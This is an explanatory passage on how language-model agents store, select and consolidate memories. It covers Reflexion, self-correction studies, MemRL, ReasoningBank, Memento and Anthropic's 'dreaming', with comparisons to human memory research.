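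The characters made several kinds of errors. Rajiv had heard that Sam was running in the local election but said he hadn't followed it closely. Tom knew what he planned to discuss at a Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party, because he had retrieved only one of the two relevant memories. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

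These last two errors look a little like human ones, since people also fill gaps in a memory with general knowledge. However, the stored sentences do not change at recall, and the model adds the false details when it writes its answer. Complete fabrication was rare. When the researchers asked the characters whom they knew, only 6 of 453 answers were invented.

### Trying again after a failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, used written reflections to improve performance on tasks. Their agent works in a loop:

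1. It attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. The evaluator can be a fixed rule, a comparison with the right answer, a set of program tests or another call to a language model.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The agent stores this reflection and starts again with it in its context. It keeps at most the last three reflections, or one in programming tasks.

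The third step is a form of credit assignment. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

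The explanation was wrong, because the order had not been the problem. The agent even took the mug first again. The note about the lamp's location was what helped.

Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 134 such household tasks, which it carried out in text. The simulation signaled only when a task was complete, so a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of learning, the agent completed 130 tasks. Its completion rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of the same agent without reflections, which could also retry but stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Extra tries alone therefore did not explain the gain. But the objects were in the same places on every attempt, so remembering a location could be enough to succeed. The result does not show that the agent had learned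 lessons it could use in another house.

An agent can perform better when it sees a written reflection on its last attempt as well as a record of the attempt. Shinn and colleagues tested this on 100 questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy was 8 percentage points higher when the agent saw both than when it saw only the record.

### Programming and the need for good tests

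For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its program against them. It never saw the official tests that determined its score. The baseline was a single attempt by GPT-4.

| Programming problems (per cent solved) | GPT-4 | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
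| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The gain in the last row is only three problems, from three to six out of 40. The third row, for MBPP in Python, is more informative. There, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues blame the poor result on these false passes, which end the loop before the agent has fixed its program.

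False passes can't fully explain the lower score, though. If a wrong program passes on the first attempt, the agent submits the same program it would have submitted with only one attempt. To score lower than a single attempt, other than by chance, it must also have replaced correct programs with wrong ones. It had many chances to do this, because 59 per cent of the programs that failed its tests on MBPP were correct.

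The 50 Rust problems showed more directly what the tests and the reflections each contributed. With tests but no written reflections, the agent solved 60 per cent, no better than the baseline. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it could not tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful changes. With both, it solved 68 per cent.

Reflexion's benefit also depends on the model and the task. A much weaker model solved 26 per cent of the HumanEval problems with or without it. In a simulated online shop, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts and wrote unhelpful reflections. Shinn and colleagues think success there required more varied searches than their agent tried.

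### Self-correction without outside feedback

In several of these experiments, the agent got information it would not have in ordinary use. After each attempt at the Wikipedia questions, for example, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this mattered. Models reviewed and revised their answers up to twice. In one condition the process stopped as soon as the answer was right, and in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

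| Model and test (per cent correct) | First answer | Stopped when right | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, Wikipedia questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |

Without the correct answers to tell them when to stop, every model tested got worse at mathematics and common-sense questions. Knowing when to stop helps even a model that learns nothing from its mistakes. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining ones after each wrong answer, its score would have risen from 75.8 to about 88 per cent in two rounds. Elimination could therefore account for almost all of its gain.

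Later research gives a less bleak picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights and found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The net effect of a revision is

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, recovery is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and harm is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose recovery is 30 per cent and harm is 5 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent gains 12 points and loses 3. One that starts at 95 per cent gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75, so it ends up worse. A strong model therefore has to be very good at leaving correct answers alone.

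Models correct their own answers best when the answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that involved assigning true or false to variables to satisfy a formula. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check by substituting the values. On average, the models eliminated about two-thirds of their errors by reviewing their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 76 to 94 per cent correct, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of the answers from right to wrong. On difficult reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the gains were mostly smaller, and models sometimes changed over 13 per cent from right to wrong.

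Part of the problem may also be that models don't look for mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they appear to be someone else's. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made them more likely to correct it. Even so, a test that shows whether there is a mistake is more useful than a model that can find one when prompted.

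### When reviewing past performance helps people

People generally improve by reviewing what they did. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis of 46 studies, in which people who held such reviews performed about 25 per cent better than control groups. According to *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths*, a more recent analysis confirmed the benefit. The reviews studied were mostly organised reviews of exercises or real work, in which people usually have some idea how things turned out, so these analyses do not show that people can find their own mistakes without outside feedback.

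Reviewing successes as well as failures seems to help. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) studied soldiers who did a series of navigation exercises. Those who discussed both their successes and failures after each day improved more than those who discussed only failures. At the start, both groups had a more detailed understanding of their failures than of their successes, so they may have had more left to learn from what went well.

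Imagining an alternative can also help people improve at a task. In *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* (Hammell and Chan, 2016), 42 people practised a simulated physical task on a computer. Between attempts, some thought about how the last one might have gone differently or how the next one might go, while others did something unrelated. Both kinds of imagining led to more improvement than the unrelated task, although the experiment was small. This is the closest human parallel to Reflexion, whose notes describe a past mistake and a better next attempt.

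Going over a failure does not always help. Psychologists distinguish purposeful analysis from brooding, in which people dwell on what went wrong without looking for a solution. *Rumination and Rebound from Failure as a Function of Gender and Time* found that students with a stronger tendency towards purposeful analysis did better when retested on general-knowledge questions, after adjusting for their first scores. The study compared people with different habits, so the analysis itself may not have caused the improvement.

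People can also draw the wrong conclusion. In *Reflection and self‐efficacy for clinical skills*, students described blaming poor performances on themselves and calling themselves "forgetful" or "incompetent", when inexperience or a lack of time had played an important part. A student who concludes this may lose confidence without learning what to do differently. Similarly, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that a language model's explanation for an error can conflict with the accuracy and confidence it shows in separate sessions. The lamp example shows that a fluent account of a failure may be false even when the next attempt succeeds.

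### Lessons from successes and failures

Reflexion gives an agent another try at the same task, but agents in ordinary use mostly face new ones. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that draws lessons from each task to use in later ones. The agent attempts each task in a series once and never learns for certain whether it succeeded.

After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It then writes several short lessons about strategies that worked, or about mistakes to avoid if it judged the attempt a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation. Before a new task, the agent searches for the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to its instructions. Unlike the characters in Smallville, it does not consider recency or importance.

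Ouyang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

| Test and model (per cent of tasks completed) | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 |
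| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent also needed fewer steps per WebArena task, 8.3 instead of 9.7. Retrieving records of whole past attempts helped much less than retrieving written lessons, raising the same model's success rate only to 42.1 per cent. When Ouyang and colleagues had the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing its lessons, the rate rose to 51.8 per cent, but this required much more computation.

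They also tested whether the failures were useful. On the shopping tasks, the agent completed 39.0 per cent without memory, 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7 per cent with lessons from failures as well. Most of the benefit came from successes. An earlier system that stored only successful routines dropped from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent when the researchers added failures, so an agent apparently has to treat a failure as a warning, not as an example to follow.

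The judge was right about only 72.7 per cent of the shopping tasks, but its errors matter less than Reflexion's trouble with bad tests would suggest. In simulations, the agent did about equally well whether the judge was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and somewhat better with a perfect judge. This is probably because a wrong verdict produces one piece of doubtful advice for a later task, which the agent can ignore, whereas in self-correction a wrong verdict can immediately lead the agent to abandon a correct answer.

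Storing written conclusions is now common. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers on agent memory and describes a typical cycle in which agents record their experiences and distil them into facts and skills. Some systems have changed little from earlier designs. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion's loop with at most three stored reflections. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), another survey, finds that the Smallville retrieval score still influences newer designs, though some agents now use results to learn which memories are worth retrieving.

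Du considers self-reinforcing error the main risk of such memories. An agent that wrongly concludes that an online service always fails with a certain setting will avoid that setting and never find out that it works. The longer the agent runs, the more decisions the false note can affect. Repeatedly rewriting the notes can also introduce further errors. One remedy is to require every conclusion to cite the events behind it, as the characters in Smallville did. A person can then check the evidence, although the cited events may be unusual.

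## Learning which memories lead to success

The memory most similar to a task is not always the most useful one. Suppose an agent has to change a setting in a configuration file and finds a note about the same file, written for an older version of the program. The note matches the task almost word for word, but following it leads to failure. An agent that retrieves by similarity alone will pick the note again next time, because the failure does not make it less similar to the task.

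*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from its results which memories to use. Each memory has a utility, a number that rises when tasks done with that memory succeed and falls when they fail. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points to an earlier system, REMEMBERER (2023), that also applied reinforcement learning to a language model's stored experiences without changing the model's weights.

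### How MemRL scores its memories

Each entry in the store holds an intent (what the task was), an experience (a summary of what the agent did) and a utility, Q. The agent handles each task as follows:

1. It compares the task with the stored intents and keeps the most similar ones, up to 5 or 10, provided they pass a threshold. If none does, the model works without memories.
2. It scores these candidates and puts the best 3 or 5 in the model's context.
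3. The model attempts the task and receives a reward, r.
4. The agent updates the utility of every memory it put in the context.
5. A language model summarises the attempt, as a short plan if it succeeded or a reflection if it failed. The agent stores this as a new entry with a utility of 0.

The score in the second step is

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

where λ is 0.5. The agent first converts similarity and Q to standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations each lies above or below the average. The update in the fourth step is the running average from the slot machine examples, with α = 0.3:

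Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

*MemRL* allows rewards between −1 and 1. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a version of it for another environment that uses 1 for success and −1 for failure.

Suppose three notes pass the threshold for the configuration task. Note A, the misleading one, has a similarity of 0.8, B has 0.7, and C has 0.6. To keep the example short, suppose also that the agent uses only the best note, calculates standard scores among these three, and adds no new entries.

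| Attempt | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Note used | Result | Its new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 | A | Failure | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.35 | −0.26 | B | Success | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 | B | Success | 0.51 |

All utilities start at 0, so the agent chooses a note for its first attempt by similarity. One failure is then enough to displace A, because its utility of −0.3 is 1.4 standard deviations below the average of the three. A may have been a good note that failed through bad luck, but as long as B keeps working, the agent has no reason to try A on this task again.

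### What the convergence argument assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the utility of a memory used on one particular task approaches the average reward, β, that follows its use there. After t updates, the expected error is

(1 − α)ᵗ × (Q₀ − β)

where Q₀ is the starting utility. With α = 0.3, five uses remove 83 per cent of the expected error. The utility never stops fluctuating, but its variance settles at no more than α/(2 − α) times the variance of the rewards. For a memory that leads to success half the time, this allows a standard deviation of about 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily change the order of two memories.

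The proof assumes that the model, the evaluator and the mix of tasks stay the same, and that the agent keeps using the memory indefinitely. The last assumption fails as soon as the agent stops selecting note A.

There is also a circular dependence, because each memory has a single utility for all tasks. That utility depends on which tasks retrieve the memory, and retrieval depends on the utilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that alternately improving the choice of memories and the estimates of their utility must lead to a stable point. But that point may not be the best one, and their derivation assumes the agent chooses memories with probabilities that depend on utility, whereas the actual agent always takes the highest-scoring ones.

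### Repeated tasks and new ones

The researchers tested MemRL on five sets of tasks, with a different language model for most of them. The agent went through the same tasks ten times. For four sets, they also froze the finished memory and tested it on tasks the agent had not seen. The strongest competitor on average was MemP, which turns past attempts into reusable procedures but does not learn their value.

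| Test (per cent completed) | Repeated tasks, no memory | Repeated, MemP | Repeated, MemRL | New tasks, no memory | New, MemP | New, MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 48.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Operating system | 67.4 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Databases | 86.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Household tasks in text | 77.7 | 88.5 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
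| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7 | 52.2 | 57.0 | – | – | – |

The figures for repeated tasks come from the tenth round. In programming, memory raised scores by 11 points on repeated tasks but by only 2.3 on new ones. On the new household tasks, retrieval by similarity alone reached 95.0 per cent, four tasks out of 140 behind MemRL.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard, largely unrelated questions from many subjects, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain on it to memorising solutions over the ten rounds. A version that learned only from its own attempts at the same question, much like Reflexion, solved 61.0 per cent of the questions at least once, against 60.6 per cent for the full system. On the operating-system tasks, which resemble one another more, the full system led by 80.4 to 71.4 per cent.

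The researchers also gave a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, the exam memories that Gemini 3 Pro had collected, and Qwen's score rose from 15.0 to 53.1 per cent. They see this as a sign that the memories contain problem-solving patterns that any model can use. But the memories came from the exam's own questions, so copied solutions could explain much of the rise.

On the operating-system tasks, weighting similarity and utility equally worked best out of five settings. With similarity alone the agent stopped improving, and with utility alone its results became unstable. Removing the similarity threshold and the standard scores made the agent forget more. On average, 7.3 per cent of its failures in a round of the exam were on questions it had previously solved, compared with 4.1 per cent for the full system.

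In *RoMeRL*, a different team (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested MemRL with newer models. MemRL averaged 72.4 per cent over ten measures, against 70.1 for MemP and 67.2 without memory. The clearest evidence that similar memories can mislead an agent comes from AppWorld, where tasks involve several simulated apps. Retrieving by similarity alone lowered the share of completed tasks from 23.8 to 17.0 per cent, while MemRL raised it to 31.3.

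### Credit for memories that did not help

MemRL resembles the agents that looked up remembered returns in Atari games. Both find similar past situations, prefer what worked in them, and can change their behaviour after a single result. But in the games, the stored value belonged to an action that the agent could repeat. MemRL's utility measures how well a language model does after reading a certain text, which the model may follow, misunderstand or not need. This is why even the record of a success starts with a utility of 0, whereas Neural Episodic Control stores each new entry with a return estimated from the rewards that followed. MemRL also treats a whole task as one decision, so it has no later steps to discount.

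Another difference is that each result counts towards the utility of several memories. Utilities predicted success well. The success rate was 21.5 per cent with memories in the lowest utility band and 88.1 per cent with those in the highest. However, a memory can gain a high utility by being used alongside helpful ones, without contributing anything itself. One highly rated note in the operating-system tasks came from a failed attempt and explains that a command with no output has usually worked, so the agent should check the result. The agent succeeded 55 of the 59 times it used this note, but it completed nearly 80 per cent of these tasks overall, so the note may have helped a little or not at all.

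Yang and colleagues call the worst case the memory-reward trap, in which a useless or harmful memory gains value from successes it did not cause. Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and one memory comes up in tasks that the agent completes 80 per cent of the time with or without it. Its utility approaches 0.8, although it contributes nothing. Another memory raises the success rate on harder tasks from 20 to 50 per cent, a contribution of 0.3, but its utility approaches only 0.5. If both are candidates for the same task, the useless one has the higher utility. More experience does not fix this, because it only makes the estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 more precise.

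Trying neglected memories more often can lower performance. Yang and colleagues started MemRL with a memory store that was one-tenth noise. When they added a bonus for rarely used memories, the average noisy entry received 7.2 undeserved increases in utility over ten rounds instead of 3.7, and the final success rate fell from 79.2 to 78.4 per cent. Their own system, which reached 82.0 per cent, keeps at most four memories per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failure with the highest utility and the latest failure. It limits the damage from noise, but it still gives every memory in the context the same reward, whether or not that memory helped.

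MemQ, by a team that includes several of MemRL's designers, addresses a different gap in how memories receive credit. An agent may use memory A while solving a task, write memory B about that task, and later succeed thanks to B. MemRL would reward only B. MemQ records that the agent was using A when it wrote B, and gives A a share of the credit. The share shrinks with each further step back through the chain of memories. On five sets of interactive, programming and agent tasks, MemQ's average success rate on new tasks was 2.5 points higher than the best competitor's.

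### Training a network to choose cases

In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose among its past cases. The agent answers research questions using web search and other tools. One language model plans the work and another carries it out. Each stored case records a question, the plan and whether the answer was right.

A small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will answer question s correctly if the planner sees case c. After each attempt, training reduces the loss

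−r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the network gave a case a 90 per cent chance and the answer was wrong, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if it was right. The planner then sees the cases with the highest estimates. A case can therefore rate highly for one question and poorly for another, which MemRL's single utility cannot express. The price is a network that needs training, although the language models' weights stay fixed here too.

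Memento answered 79.4 per cent of the hidden test questions in GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, and came fourth on the leaderboard in June 2025. On seven other question sets, adding cases raised accuracy from 72.2 to 80.4 per cent, as judged by a language model. Cases collected from four of these sets also improved results on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

Learning which cases to choose added much less. After five rounds of practice, the agent scored 85.4 per cent with learned selection, 84.9 with selection by similarity and 84.5 with no cases. The agent without cases had started at 78.7, so the cases account for little of the improvement over the rounds. The agent also needed only a few cases. On a stricter measure of word overlap with the right answer, it scored 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

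Other developers go further and train agents to manage the whole memory store, including what to keep and what to delete. Huang and colleagues highlight this trend in their survey.

### When agents copy bad examples

Choosing memories well matters because language models follow examples closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve records of past tasks as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

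An agent that follows the examples in its memory will follow the bad ones too. One study compared four rules for adding records to memory, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The strict rule kept a record only if its output matched the correct answer or, in driving tasks, came close enough to the right path. The lenient rule relied on a language model's judgement.

| Rule (per cent correct) | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
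|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only what is correct | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On the hospital-records task, the agent that stored everything ended up with 2,411 records in memory and did worse than the one that kept only its original 100. To test whether errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct paths filled in, and it immediately did better. Under the two looser rules, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the agent worked, which suggests that it was copying mistakes, storing the copies and then copying those.

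They also tried deleting records that had proved unhelpful. The program removed a record if an agent had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This is a cruder version of MemRL's utility, since it decides only whether a memory stays. With strict checking, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent on hospital records and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks. Many of the deleted hospital records had looked relevant, but the agent's output had not resembled the output in those records. When the program also removed rarely used records, the hospital agent kept only 248 records and scored 42.9 per cent.

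Deleting bad memories requires knowing which tasks went badly. When the language model judged this itself, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because it deleted good examples. ReasoningBank, which stores general advice rather than answers to imitate, was much less affected by an unreliable judge. MemRL learned from the benchmarks' own scoring, which an agent in ordinary use would often lack. Zhang and colleagues warn that a checker that wrongly reports success could quickly give bad memories high utilities, though the agent can delete these memories once someone notices the problem.

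Deleting a faulty note may not remove the fault. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a wrong rule, then summarises the result and so produces the same rule again. Their agent stores only its actions and their outcomes, and writes fresh guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested, and made the fewest calls to the language model on average.

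## Turning stored episodes into general lessons

An agent that has logged in to the same website thirty times could replace its records of those logins with one short rule, which would be quicker to find and might also work on other websites. People also generalize from episodes all the time. Most adults know how to behave in a restaurant but remember few of the meals where they learned it.

Psychologists use the term consolidation for the process that turns many stored events into lasting knowledge. Some language agents imitate it by rewriting records of past tasks as general lessons. In one study, agents that kept revising their lessons became worse at problems they had already solved. Anthropic, however, reports that its Claude models benefit from "dreaming", its term for rereading their logs between tasks and correcting their notes.

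### What people keep and lose

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the cortex gradually learns from events the hippocampus replays, often during sleep. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the apparent roles of two sleep stages. In deep non-REM sleep, the brain draws general knowledge from recent events instead of simply copying them. In REM sleep, the stage most closely linked to dreaming, it connects this knowledge with what it already knows, and it may also simulate future situations.

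Most of the detail disappears along the way. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, cites research in which people could freely recall only 10 to 25 per cent of a day's details after one night. Forgetting then slows down. Zou works with a curve close to

share remaining after t nights = 15 × t^(−0.4) per cent

which gives 15 per cent after one night, 9.7 after three and 6.0 after ten. Exact wording goes sooner than the gist.

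Memories can also pick up errors when people retell them or answer questions about them. In experiments described in his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell an unfamiliar Native American folk tale, in some cases working only from the previous person's version. The story became shorter and more conventional, and canoes became boats. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed that the wording of a question can also distort memory. After showing students a film of a car accident, they asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 16 students in the first group and 7 in the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

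General knowledge also makes it faster to learn new information that fits it. Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats that already knew where to find several flavours of food in an arena could learn the locations of two new flavours in a single trial. Within two days, the rats no longer needed the hippocampus to remember the new locations.

### Agents that got worse at problems they had solved

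*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from MemRL's) tests whether language models can write reliable lessons from good experience. Many of its experiments use ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

The researchers presented the same experience to the model that writes the lessons in three ways:

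- all of it at once;
- all of it at once, but separately for each type of task, with the resulting lessons joined together;
- in a stream of small batches, with the model revising its lessons after each batch, as an agent would if it learned on the job.

The clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. When it saw all 19 solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53 per cent (10 of 19) by the tenth round.

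They repeated the streaming test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory.

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

An average of 58.5 per cent means that the model often failed on puzzles it "could solve". The first row probably overstates how well the agent does without memory. If the researchers chose the 33 puzzles because the model had solved them in these ten runs, some of the successes were lucky, and the model would miss a few puzzles in ten new runs. The perfect score on the 19 puzzles may be inflated for the same reason. But luck in the selection can't explain why the lessons written in one go did no harm. It also can't explain the fall of almost 17 points between the first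 round and the tenth, because the researchers had chosen the puzzles before both rounds.

Stronger models and more freedom did not prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose coding agent with four models, giving it full control over its memory so it could inspect, revise or delete anything it had written.

| Model (per cent correct) | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
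|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Because the best score is the highest of a series, later scores would look worse by chance alone. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished 10 points lower than they scored without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points higher than it did without memory, so its memory still helped.

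The same pattern appeared in other tasks. In a simulated online shop, one lesson-writing system succeeded 64 per cent of the time after learning from 8 examples but only 20 per cent after 128, no better than with no memory. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems, and every one declined from its peak in at least one setting. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so prompt length did not explain the declines.

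### How lessons go wrong

One cause is that the model groups the wrong experiences together. The stream contained six types of puzzle, and an agent that could keep examples took 71 steps and 568 examples to collect some of every type. An agent that had to write lessons at every step could not wait that long, and often merged examples from different types into one lesson.

Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. For example, one household task requires the agent to move an object, and another requires it to clean the object first. A lesson from the first task to carry objects straight to their destination will mislead the agent in the second unless it includes when to do so. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, agents that kept revising one shared set of lessons collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as agents that started afresh for each task.

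The opposite error occurs when all the examples are alike. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described those particular grids instead of the method for solving them.

A single bad lesson can make an agent much less successful. In the online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Its success rate rose when the researchers deleted that routine.

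They then varied what the model could see and do when it updated its lessons, using the same puzzles in the same order.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

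The model gained only 6.8 points when it could add lessons but no longer rewrite them, and a further 20 when Zhang and colleagues also hid the old lessons. Seeing earlier mistakes while writing new lessons may therefore do about as much harm as rewriting, if not more, although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging step. The final 6.6 points are lost when records are first turned into lessons, because that step drops some useful information.

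ReasoningBank adds new lessons without editing old ones, which may be why its lessons helped. Its designers found that written lessons worked better than records of whole attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly found the reverse.

### Keeping the original records

In another experiment, the agent had two stores, one for original examples and one for lessons. At each step, it could retain an example, delete an entry, or consolidate several examples into a lesson. The researchers compared three versions:

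- a forced version, which had to consolidate at every step and could not carry examples over to the next;
- a free version, which chose among the three actions;
- a version that could retain and delete examples but never write lessons.

The free version quickly filled its store of examples, wrote few lessons, and was about twice as accurate as the forced version. The version that wrote no lessons did at least as well as the free one. When the researchers removed the free version's examples and left only its lessons, its accuracy fell to that of an agent with no memory.

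Simply showing the model its old records also worked well on some tasks other than these puzzles. On text-based household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time with no memory, 90 per cent with all its records, and between 58 and 79 per cent with three systems that wrote lessons without the correct solutions. On tasks involving simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68 per cent with no memory, 66 per cent with all its records, and 74 per cent with the best of those systems.

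These tests put everything in the model's context, which becomes impossible as records accumulate. Zhang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, agents will eventually need lessons. A larger store also has to be searched well. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically retrieved only six entries before each task. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

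Old records also become false when the world changes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. This fits the finding that agents did better when they could delete lessons as well as add them.

### Rereading the logs between tasks

Dreaming grew out of an idea called sleep-time compute. In 2025, researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, had a language model study a text and write down potentially useful conclusions before anyone asked a question about it. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation when answering. Dreaming uses the same idle time to work on an agent's memory.

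Anthropic launched dreaming in May as a feature of its ready-made system for running agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). The company explained its reasoning in November in *The components of agent memory* (2026). An agent that takes notes as it works has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. When it looks back later, it can see which notes were wrong and what it left out.

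By "memory", Anthropic means knowledge from experience that lasts from one session to the next. As 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) explains, this excludes changes to the model's weights, what the model picks up within one conversation, and the summaries it writes when its context fills up. The process has three stages:

1. While Claude works, the system keeps a full log of each session, and Claude can also save notes to a folder.
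2. When no one is using the agent, Claude rereads the logs and compares them with its notes.
3. It corrects mistakes, fills gaps, and organises what it knows into linked pages like those of a wiki. It also picks out a few important notes to load at the start of every session.

*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) gives an example from Pokémon Red, in which Claude had written down the wrong location for a building. It trusted the note and kept repeating the same mistake. During dreaming, it compared the note with the log of what it had seen and corrected the error. It later got past that part of the game.

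The notes that load at the start of every session have to stay short because they take up room in the context, and too many of them make the model worse at following instructions.

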